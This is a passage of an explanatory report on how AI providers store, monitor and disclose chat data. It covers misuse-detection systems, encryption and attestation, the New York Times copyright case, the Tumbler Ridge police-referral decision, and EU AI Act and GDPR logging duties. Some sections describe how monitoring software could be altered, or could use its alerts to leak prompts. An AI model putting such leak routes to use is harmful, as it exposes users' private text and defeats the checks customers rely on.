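OpenAI would have only the category and severity, which would probably be the same for an authorised test and a real attack. If OpenAI restricted the account, the chain could explain the activity and send supporting records. But those records might describe unrepaired weaknesses in the website, so the chain would have to either disclose them or go without access until it settled the matter another way.

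Most flags can be false when misuse is rare, so this choice could come up more often than real attacks do. That is a strong argument for having the customer review alerts first. But the customer's security team, if tired, might get used to closing false alarms and close a real one too. If only the customer received the alert, nobody at the provider could question the decision.

### What encryption and attestation can prove

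The main objection to both systems is that the provider's software can still read the text, even though its staff can't. The software company MindStudio calls Anthropic's arrangement closer to "zero data custody", with Anthropic keeping a standing permission to read the data.

The criticism of the label is fair because engineers write and update the monitoring software, and an engineer with enough access could change it to save a copy of every prompt. An intruder in the provider's systems could do the same. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design EFS, told Anthropic that the bank keeps custody "while Anthropic operates the detection". This arrangement may suit the bank, but the bank must still trust the detection software.

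#### Encryption

Encryption makes the pharmacy chain's records unreadable without the key, which protects them if someone steals a disk or copies the contents of the storage account. It doesn't protect the text during analysis, because ordinary software has to decrypt a prompt before a classifier can process it.

A customer-managed key adds some control over this step. According to Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*, the customer's cloud provider records every operation that Anthropic performs with the key. If the chain normally saw 2,000 key operations a day and one day saw 50,000, it could ask why or withdraw Anthropic's permission to use the key.

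The log records only that Anthropic used the key, not whether the software compared the decrypted prompt with earlier ones or saved a copy. The number of logged operations can also understate how much data was decrypted. In OpenAI's general key system, for example, a data key held in memory could decrypt more data without another log entry.

#### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a program is using it. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that the company running the servers can't see the data inside, even with root access (full administrative control). The article cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as services that already use such a private cloud.

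With this isolation, the monitoring program could read the programmer's question, but an OpenAI or Anthropic engineer with control of the server couldn't. The pharmacy chain would still have to trust the maker of the hardware. It would also need to know that the server was running the right program, since the isolation would equally protect a program that didn't do what the provider claimed.

#### Remote attestation

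Remote attestation lets a customer check which program is running on a distant machine. The hardware produces a signed report, as Sun and Guzzo (2026) show in *Private AI*, a presentation about TikTok's work on verifiable computing. A typical check for a monitoring system would work like this:

1. The server loads the monitoring program into the trusted execution environment.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program and signs a report that contains it.
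3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the version it has approved.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to that program.

If an engineer had added a line that saved every prompt, the hash would be different and the program wouldn't get the key.

Attestation can't show that the approved program was trustworthy. If the approved version already contained that line, every check would still succeed. Somebody has to read the code, and the provider has good reason not to publish all of it, because attackers could study the detection rules. An independent auditor could inspect the code privately, but then the customer would be relying on the auditor.

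Restricting what an alert can contain can limit the damage from a mistake in the program. Suppose OpenAI used 16 categories and four levels of severity (invented numbers). That would allow 16 × 4 = 64 possible alerts, so one alert could carry at most 6 bits of information, less than the 8 bits a computer normally uses to store one letter. A faulty or malicious program would need many alerts to reveal even a short prompt, and the customer would have a chance to notice them. This protection works only if the program has no other way to send data out.

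OpenAI's August announcement and Anthropic's September one describe who may see the data and who controls the keys. Neither mentions confidential computing or attestation. Customers who need technical proof that the software can't leak their text would therefore need to ask each company which parts of its system run in protected hardware, and whether customers can check the attestation reports themselves.

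#### The difficulties OpenAI lists

OpenAI is studying these methods. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads its Private Stack team, discussed them in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk for the computing association USENIX. Tetali argues that they can provide stronger guarantees than a written policy and that safety doesn't require routine human access to users' data. The talk's summary lists trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals, incidents and software updates as challenges.

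A trust boundary separates the parts of a system that can read the text from those that can't. The model, like the monitor, has to read the programmer's question, so if the model runs on ordinary servers, the text is exposed there before it reaches the monitor, even if the monitor is protected.

Software updates are awkward because every change to the program changes its hash. If the pharmacy chain has to approve each version, an urgent update that detects a new kind of attack could wait for days. If the chain lets the provider approve updates, the provider can also approve a version that saves prompts. One compromise would be to publish the hash of every version in a log that nobody can alter, so auditors could examine an update after its release. This would make a bad update easier to discover but wouldn't stop it from running.

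Privacy also makes routine operation harder. When a classifier starts flagging harmless questions about refills, an engineer would usually read some of the flagged questions to find the fault. If the data is protected, the engineer needs customers to share examples or has to reproduce the fault with invented ones. OpenAI's appeals process also depends on what the customer is willing to disclose.

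The drawback of leaving logs with the customer could be greatest during a serious incident. When Anthropic investigated the Claude Code hacking campaign in 2025, its records helped it identify and notify victims. Under PSP, OpenAI might know only that a customer had triggered a severe hacking alert, while the targets' names were in the customer's storage. OpenAI would then have to rely on the customer to find those names and warn the targets, which a dishonest customer wouldn't do. Gogia makes the related point that PSP detects misuse but doesn't provide a forensic record. The customer has to keep and examine the evidence.

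## Stored consumer chats in the courts and in police referrals

OpenAI stores the conversations of ordinary ChatGPT users, few of whom have a negotiated contract or a security team. Two disputes involved such conversations. In one, news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright obtained millions of chats from people with no part in the lawsuit. In the other, OpenAI banned a user in June 2025 without telling the police, and eight months later that person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

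### An order to keep what users had deleted

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers brought similar cases. They allege that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduces those articles in its answers. To support the second claim, they asked for chat logs during discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which the two sides must exchange relevant evidence.

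When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, OpenAI normally erases it from its systems within 30 days, so some of those logs were disappearing. In January 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling discovery, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked why it couldn't separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws. In an *Order* dated 13 May, Wang (2025) then directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

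Lightcap (2025), in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*, listed the services affected:

| Covered by the order | Spared |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API traffic without zero data retention (ZDR) | API traffic on ZDR endpoints |

The order didn't affect ZDR traffic because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve. Wang clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise chats. If the pharmacy chain used the ordinary API for its refill assistant, the order covered its patients' messages, including those from patients who didn't know OpenAI was involved.

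OpenAI argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. In a second *Order* three days later, Wang explained that they might, because people who used ChatGPT to get around the Times' paywall could delete those chats after hearing about the lawsuit. If many users did this, any sample of the surviving logs would understate how often ChatGPT copied articles.

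Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they may be infringing copyright. But people also delete chats about illnesses, debts and family arguments. OpenAI (2025) objected that no evidence in the record justified overriding the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users. Wang had invited the parties to suggest a way to test whether deleted chats differed from the rest. The inference was a reasonable ground for keeping the chats until such a test was done, but a much weaker one for keeping them indefinitely.

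Wang had told OpenAI in May that the preservation order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). OpenAI's continuing duty to preserve chats ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had identified.

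In October 2025, OpenAI said the remaining data dated from April to September that year and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it. The data probably starts before the May order because of the 30-day delay in erasing deleted chats. A chat deleted on 20 April could still have been awaiting erasure on 13 May.

### Twenty million conversations

The preservation order required OpenAI to keep chats but did not require it to give them to anyone. The publishers wanted a sample to examine. They proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, later asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

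Even 20 million isn't excessive for measuring something so rare. OpenAI's expert later found 24 verbatim reproductions of the publishers' articles in the sample:

24 / 20,000,000 = 0.00012%

At that rate, a random sample of 200,000 chats would contain 0.24 reproductions on average and would have about a 79 per cent chance of containing none.

The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI proposed to search it for relevant terms and for runs of words that matched the publishers' articles, and to produce only the conversations it found. The publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations would be relevant in this way, or 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million. The parties could have used data about the other chats, such as classifier labels, without reading them.

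In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after de-identifying them, and in December declined to reconsider. Wang reasoned that conversations without news content were also relevant because they bore on OpenAI's defences. OpenAI says people mostly use ChatGPT for purposes that don't infringe copyright, and those conversations could confirm or undermine that claim.

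OpenAI's (2025) privacy argument in its appeal to Stein was stronger than the one it had made about preservation. A chat about someone's immigration status, finances or confidential sources is still private after de-identification removes names, contact details and identifying numbers. The users had no part in the case and no opportunity to object. The Times, by contrast, had objected to handing over its own staff's chats with a tool built on OpenAI's models, and the court had protected those chats.

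Stein affirmed Wang's orders in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he found three safeguards adequate: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, their de-identification, and a protective order restricting what the parties could do with the evidence. He also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

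That last point applies to almost everything a chatbot provider stores, so users depend on the safeguards a judge imposes, however intimate the text. OpenAI's search would have exposed far fewer people, but matching runs of words finds copied passages and can miss close paraphrases. The publishers would also have learned little about the conversations that the search left out.

OpenAI complied. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes access controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify and produce two more sets, of 78 million and 10 million logs, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). These 88 million logs were of particular interest because they predated OpenAI's filter for blocking the reproduction of protected books and articles, according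 to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

### A dispute about the record itself

OpenAI had fought to withhold the chats, but they ended up helping its case. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, relies on the 24 matches to argue that ChatGPT almost never reproduces news articles. It adds that the publishers' own experts found similar or lower rates, the highest being 0.00011 per cent, and that the longest passages were 29 and 43 words.

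If a rate of about 1.2 verbatim reproductions per million conversations held across all of OpenAI's stored chats, every 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 of them.

The publishers say the sample is unreliable. In July, in a request for sanctions against OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) made several accusations:

- OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, so nobody could search them, and continued deleting after the May 2025 order.
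- It replaced millions of the logs that the publishers had selected for the sample.
- It removed so much text during de-identification that the logs became "unusable".
- It told the court it couldn't readily search its logs, although it had already done such searches.

The publishers want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million chats and to find that the logs contain substantial copying. OpenAI answers that the publishers have mischaracterised events and are complaining about routine practices in a large lawsuit, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The public version of the publishers' motion blacks out much of the testimony about OpenAI's searches, so outsiders can't judge that accusation.

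OpenAI says its stored chats are hard to search because it compresses older conversations before moving them to long-term storage, leaving only a few details, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentions the Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. A provider can therefore hold a record for years without being able to search its contents quickly.

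OpenAI said de-identification left private material in the chats, while the publishers said it removed too much. Both claims can be true of the same software, which makes the dispute harder to settle. If the software replaces a mayor's name throughout, a search for the exact wording of an article about the mayor may fail, while a user's account of a divorce remains readable in another chat.

OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked on 4 September for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a US rule that permits some copying without permission. The publishers haven't yet sought summary judgment on their claims against OpenAI about ChatGPT's answers, because they want a decision on sanctions first, PPC Land reported. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the parties were still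 waiting for a ruling.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

According to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, OpenAI's automated misuse monitoring flagged the account in June 2025 for conversations describing scenarios involving gun violence. OpenAI then sent the account to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken its rules and whether to tell the police.

OpenAI banned the account and didn't contact the police. Its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canadian ministers on 26 February that, based on what the company could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff had considered referring the account to police.

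After the shooting on 10 February 2026, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*. Once the attacker's name was public, OpenAI discovered that the attacker had used a second ChatGPT account, and it gave that account to the police as well. OpenAI had banned the first account, but its system for recognising banned users who return had missed the second.

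O'Leary's letter also says that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria some months earlier, working with experts in mental health, behaviour and policing. The new criteria recognise that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. According to the letter, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today. After meeting the ministers, OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who open new accounts, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

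According to O'Leary, OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria for police referrals before the shooting, but it still didn't refer the account it had banned while the old criteria were in force. She doesn't mention any review of earlier bans against the new criteria.

#### The province's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a US federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s reporting, says the province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation is based on accounts whistleblowers gave to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI had earlier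 said its staff made the decision after considering a referral, and the court has not yet ruled on the dispute.

The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). As a party to a US lawsuit, the province can now ask for the chats in discovery, as the publishers did. In that case, which is about OpenAI's failure to warn, the company could have to disclose text it originally kept and reviewed to enforce its own rules.

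### Where to set the threshold

The account crossed OpenAI's thresholds for an automated flag, human review and a ban, but not for a police referral. The people deciding had the relevant conversations, but they needed a rule about how much evidence justified calling the police.

The wording of OpenAI's rule varies between its statements. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, quoted the test as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others", while O'Leary's version says "credible and imminent". A credible plan with no date would meet the first test but fail the second.

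A simple calculation shows what any such threshold has to balance. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged person will carry out an attack. Let *B* be the harm that a referral would prevent, on average, if the danger is real, and *C* the harm it would do if the person is harmless. A referral does more good than harm when:

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*)

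If *B* is 999 times as large as *C*, the threshold is 1/1,000, so OpenAI should call the police about someone with a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking, even though 999 out of 1,000 such people would be harmless. If the police could prevent only one attack in ten, perhaps because they often have no legal grounds to act on a chat, *B* falls to a tenth and the threshold rises to about 1 per cent.

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but the formula shows where people disagree. People who want more referrals tend to think *B* is enormous, while those who want fewer think *C* is larger than it looks or doubt that anyone can estimate *p* from a conversation.

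#### The case for privacy

The best argument against routine scanning and referral is that, to find a few dangerous people, OpenAI has to examine what everyone else typed in the belief that nobody would read it. In its December 2025 brief against handing chats to the publishers, the company gave examples of how people use chatbots, such as writing an intimate letter, asking about immigration status and managing personal finances. The same privacy concern applies equally to scanning.

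Violent language is also a poor guide to intentions. A novelist may plan a fictional shooting in detail, and a person frightened by their own thoughts may describe them to get help. A police visit could be humiliating for either, and dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis. If users learn that such chats can lead to a police visit, some of the people who most need help will stop asking for it. This harm falls on people OpenAI never refers, so it is easy to leave out of *C*.

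A company can't guarantee that text it keeps for safety will be used only for safety. The copyright case showed that a court can order the same provider to preserve chats its users have deleted, and to give millions of other chats to a company suing it.

#### The case for public safety

British Columbia replies in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Its argument is strongest when it points out that OpenAI's software had already scanned the chats, its reviewers had examined the account, and the company had judged the conduct serious enough for a ban. Not calling the police at that point spared one person some further loss of privacy but did nothing to protect the privacy of the millions of other users whose chats the software also scanned.

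The ban also did little to protect anyone outside ChatGPT, since the person could open another account. Police may be able to find out whether someone has access to weapons or has alarmed other people, which a chatbot company usually can't. A referral lets police combine that information with the chats before deciding whether to act.

This is a good argument for referring cases that people have already reviewed and found alarming. It is less persuasive as a defence of scanning everyone, because it assumes the scanning is already happening. It also doesn't establish how the RCMP would have responded in June 2025, which the province will probably have to address to show that a call would have prevented the attack.

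### If the chats had stayed on users' devices

Suppose OpenAI had run the model on its own servers, as it does now, but stored each chat only on the user's phone or computer.

If users had held the only copies of their chats, the May 2025 order in the copyright case would have had nothing to preserve, just as it had no effect on ZDR traffic. The publishers could have asked individual users for copies, but they would first have had to find those users, and anyone who had used ChatGPT to avoid a paywall could have deleted their chats. Wang would have been more worried about missing evidence.

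Without stored chats, the publishers could still have tested the model. Their experts did so with more than 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 per cent of the works at issue. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen works and found no copying in over 68,000 answers. Such tests show what a model can be made to reproduce, but not how often real users received copied articles. OpenAI would not have had its figure of 24 in 20 million, and the publishers would not have had the chance to challenge it. OpenAI could have compared each answer with the articles as it was sent and kept only a running count, but the publishers would have had no way to check that count.

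If OpenAI had not stored chats, a classifier could still have flagged the Tumbler Ridge account's messages as they arrived, and OpenAI could have closed the account. But a human reviewer would have had little more than a score and a category, which is weak evidence for a call to the police. OpenAI could have made an exception for flagged conversations and saved them, as Anthropic may do under ZDR, but it would then have held the most sensitive chats on its servers.

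If OpenAI had not stored the chats, it could have told the RCMP after the shooting that it had banned the account and why, but not what the user had written. The police would have had to look for the chats on the attacker's devices, which they were reviewing anyway. OpenAI couldn't have reassessed the conversations under its new criteria, and British Columbia would have had no chat history to demand from it.

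If the model had also run on the user's device, OpenAI would never have received the messages, and there would have been no flag in June 2025.

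## Legal duties to keep and to delete records

The preservation order in the New York Times case made one company keep chats as evidence for a lawsuit. The European Union's AI Act will make many businesses keep logs routinely, but the GDPR limits how long they can keep personal data and lets people ask for its deletion. The AI Act's duties depend on who controls a log, so where a business stores conversations also determines who must keep the records.

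### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 concerns a system's design. A high-risk AI system must be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes for these logs:

- to identify situations where the system may present a risk or where someone has substantially modified it;
- to help the company that sells the system monitor it after sale;
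- to help the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation.

Article 19 requires the system's "provider", and Article 26(6) its "deployer", to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Each must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

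The Act uses "provider" differently from the AI industry. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider is generally the organisation that develops the system or has it developed. The deployer is the organisation that uses it. A company such as OpenAI may be neither if it only supplies the underlying model. The Act doesn't define "control".

The EU's AI law leaves most companies to work out which events to record. Only remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd, has a fixed list: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Official technical standards should eventually help, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality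 management.

### Which systems are high-risk, and from when

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, education, credit assessment or law enforcement. The pharmacy chain's refill assistant would probably fall outside both groups unless it counted as a medical device, so the Act wouldn't require anyone to keep its logs.

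Software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates is on the Annex III list. Systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, are exempt unless they profile people. A program that only converts CVs to one file format might be exempt, but one that scores applicants wouldn't be. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include practical examples.

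None of the log-keeping duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It didn't change Articles 12, 19 or 26.

Systems already on the market on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment tool launched in November 2027 without these duties, while a rival using a similar tool launched two months later would have them. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

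### One recruitment assistant, three designs

Suppose the pharmacy chain has shops in Ireland and uses an assistant to help hire pharmacists. A software company launches the assistant in January 2028 and runs it on an OpenAI model. The assistant interviews applicants by chat and scores them out of 100, and a recruiter decides whom to invite. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the pharmacy chain is the deployer. OpenAI supplies a component, so Articles 19 and 26(6) don't require it to keep anything.

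An applicant has her interview on 10 January. The chain rejects her on 24 January, and she complains on 1 May. The table shows what each party might still have on that date, assuming OpenAI applies its usual retention periods and nobody has deleted anything early.

| Design | Software company | Pharmacy chain | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateless API | The transcript and event log, if its server saved them | The score and the recruiter's decision | Nothing, because its 30-day log has expired |
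| Provider-held thread | Its event log and the conversation's identifier | The score and the recruiter's decision | The messages, but perhaps not the instructions |
| Customer-held memory | A record that the assistant opened a file | The file as it is now, the score and the decision | Nothing, because its 30-day log has expired |

With the stateless API, the software company's server assembles every request and receives every reply, so it can record the whole exchange. The main risk is that it saves too little. If the pharmacy chain runs the software on its own servers instead, the chain controls the logs and has the duty to keep them.

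With the provider-held thread, OpenAI's stored conversation may be an incomplete record, though the software company might treat it as its log. Suppose the company sends its scoring rules, including one that favours hospital experience, in the `instructions` field. OpenAI stores that field only with the response and may delete it after 30 days. By May, an investigator might be able to read the whole interview but not the rules that produced the score.

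The software company could argue that it did not control the missing record for the full six months. A regulator could answer that the company was able to retrieve the response through the API for the first 30 days, and that Article 12 required it to build a system that could record such events. The Act doesn't define control, so this could be a real dispute.

The gap is wider when the customer holds the memory. Suppose the assistant saves a note on the chain's server that the applicant can work nights. A recruiter mistakenly changes it to say she can't, the assistant reads the note and lowers her score, and the recruiter then corrects the note. The software company's log records only that the assistant opened the file, and the chain has only the corrected version, so no party has the text that lowered the score. The note also may not count as an automatically generated log, in which case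 the six-month duty wouldn't apply to it.

#### A contract term that closes the gap

The contracts could require one party to keep the complete event log for an agreed period, and the others to hand over their part of the record before deleting it. All parties would use the same applicant and session numbers in their entries so that the parts can be matched.

If the software company kept the records, it would copy each response from OpenAI, including the instructions, as soon as OpenAI created it. The chain would report the version number and hash of every memory file the assistant opened, and keep the old versions for the same period.

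The Act already requires a written agreement between the software company and OpenAI that specifies the information, technical access and other help the software company needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendments, breaching this requirement can lead to a fine. The pharmacy chain isn't a party to that agreement, so it needs a similar term in its own contract with the software company. A small software company may have little power to change OpenAI's standard terms, so it has good reason to make its own copies of records instead of asking OpenAI to keep them longer.

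If a recruiter skips the software company and pastes applications into a general-purpose chatbot, the chain can become the provider itself and take on the Article 19 duty, because it is using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose. The chatbot's maker would then normally have to give the chain documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

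If OpenAI built and sold the recruitment assistant itself, the EU's AI Office would generally supervise it. Without waiting for a lawsuit, the office could order OpenAI to keep all the data the office considered necessary to assess compliance.

### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to information about identifiable people, which includes almost everything in a job interview. It limits collection to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation). It also prohibits keeping data in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires (storage limitation), but does not set a number of days. People can also ask for their data to be erased, subject to exceptions.

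These duties fall mainly on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and must follow its instructions. One company can be a processor for one use of the data and a controller for another.

| Party | Role under the AI Act | Likely role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy chain | Deployer | Controller for its hiring |
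| Software company | Provider | Processor for the interviews, but probably controller for logs it keeps to meet its own legal duty |
| OpenAI | Supplier of the model | Processor for the replies, but possibly controller for data it keeps for its own purposes |

The roles depend on the facts. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, took this approach to companies that collect training data from the web.

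Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, data protection law applies to personal data processed under the Act, and the Act doesn't affect the GDPR apart from two specific provisions. But a duty to keep a log can give a company a lawful reason to hold personal data.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) suggest how far this reason extends, although they concern another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to protect minors. The EDPB says this duty can justify processing personal data only if the controller demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. The duty alone doesn't justify permanently storing a user's age after an age check, the EDPB adds. By analogy, the pharmacy chain could use Article 26(6) to justify keeping a record of each score, but would need a further reason to keep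 every word of the interview.

### Keeping events without the whole conversation

Article 12 requires a record of relevant events, and for recruitment it doesn't mention conversation text. The software company could therefore keep an event log for at least six months and delete the transcripts sooner. One entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 10 January 2028, 14:06 |
| Applicant | Number 417 |
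| Model and instructions | The model's version and a hash of the scoring rules |
| Memory | Version 3 of the applicant's note |
| Event | Score fell from 71 to 58 after message 9 |
| Human decision | Recruiter 12 accepted the score |

The software company would keep one copy of each set of scoring rules, so that an investigator could use the hash to find the right one. The rules contain no personal data, and thousands of entries can refer to the same copy.

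appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* gives engineers similar advice. It recommends a log of each time the system runs, with accompanying details, to identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect changes in how the system performs. That first use may require some of the input text. The software company could save only the passages that triggered an error or a large change in score.

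The chain could keep the list that links number 417 to the applicant's name in a separate, more restricted system. Replacing identifying details in this way is called pseudonymisation, and the EDPB recommends it for web-scraped training data, along with other measures such as filters. Pseudonymised data is still personal data under the GDPR, so the applicant could still ask to see it.

The software company could also save a keyed hash of the transcript before deleting it. If the applicant had kept a copy, the company could check it against the hash. Someone who stole the log but not the key could not use the hash to test guesses about short messages.

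*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures, such as confusion about who is responsible for a decision, come from how people and AI systems work together, and that a log of inputs, outputs and timestamps doesn't capture them. In the example, an investigator would want to know whether the recruiter considered the score of 58 or accepted every score within two seconds.

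Deployers will need this kind of evidence anyway. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight, when they need a named reviewer and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. But keeping such a log also means monitoring the recruiter, whose own data the GDPR protects.

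### Where the duties still conflict

The event log shows that the applicant's score fell after message 9. Without the text of that message, nobody can tell whether she gave a wrong answer about drug interactions or mentioned that she was pregnant. Someone investigating discrimination may therefore most need the message that is also the most sensitive in the interview.

A 2026 amendment to the AI Act, Article 4a, lets companies use sensitive data to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and other parties must not have access to it. That last condition is harder to meet when the provider, OpenAI, stores the thread, because the software company would have to argue that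 a processor acting on its instructions isn't an "other party".

Erasure requests cause a different problem because they can remove evidence that the person later needs. If, on 1 March, the applicant asked the chain to delete her data, the chain could refuse for entries it has a legal duty to keep. It would normally have to delete the rest of the transcript unless it needed the text for a legal claim. It would also have to pass the request to the software company and OpenAI, and find any memory files and old versions. By the time she complained on 1 May, the best evidence might be gone. In *EU digital laws*, the IAPP notes that personal data in logs kept under the Act can complicate people's rights to access, correct and erase it.

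Six months may also be too short. In Ireland, people normally have six months to bring a discrimination claim and can get up to 12 with good reason. If the software company kept the interview log for exactly six months, it would delete the log on 10 July, about two weeks before the normal deadline for a claim about the rejection on 24 January. The requirement to keep logs for an "appropriate" period supports keeping them longer. The GDPR allows this if the company can justify it, but keeping everything for five years just in case would be hard to justify.

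There is still no official guidance on these conflicts, though the EDPB and the European Commission are writing joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act. In June 2026, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that a draft could come soon and that they might adopt the final version by the end of the year, but no draft appears to have been published by early December. The rules may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reported that proposed GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in summer 2026.

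### Incident deadlines in California and New York

Two US state laws require developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents, which include deaths or injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, normally gives developers 15 days to report. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

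Neither law appears to require anyone to keep the conversations needed to write such a report. SB 53's retention rule covers safety documents. A developer that blacks out part of a document it has to publish must keep the full information for five years.

The reporting deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident. Suppose an incident happens on 1 March 2027 and OpenAI discovers it on 15 April. Its report would be due on 18 April in New York and 30 April in California, but an ordinary 30-day log would have expired on 31 March. OpenAI could therefore meet both deadlines with a report containing very little evidence.

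Under the AI Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities, and must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months (European Commission, *Article 26*). The US laws put the reporting duty on the developer, even when a customer holds the records. If the conversation were in a customer's storage under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have three days to obtain the text for its New York report, but the RAISE Act would not require the customer to provide it.
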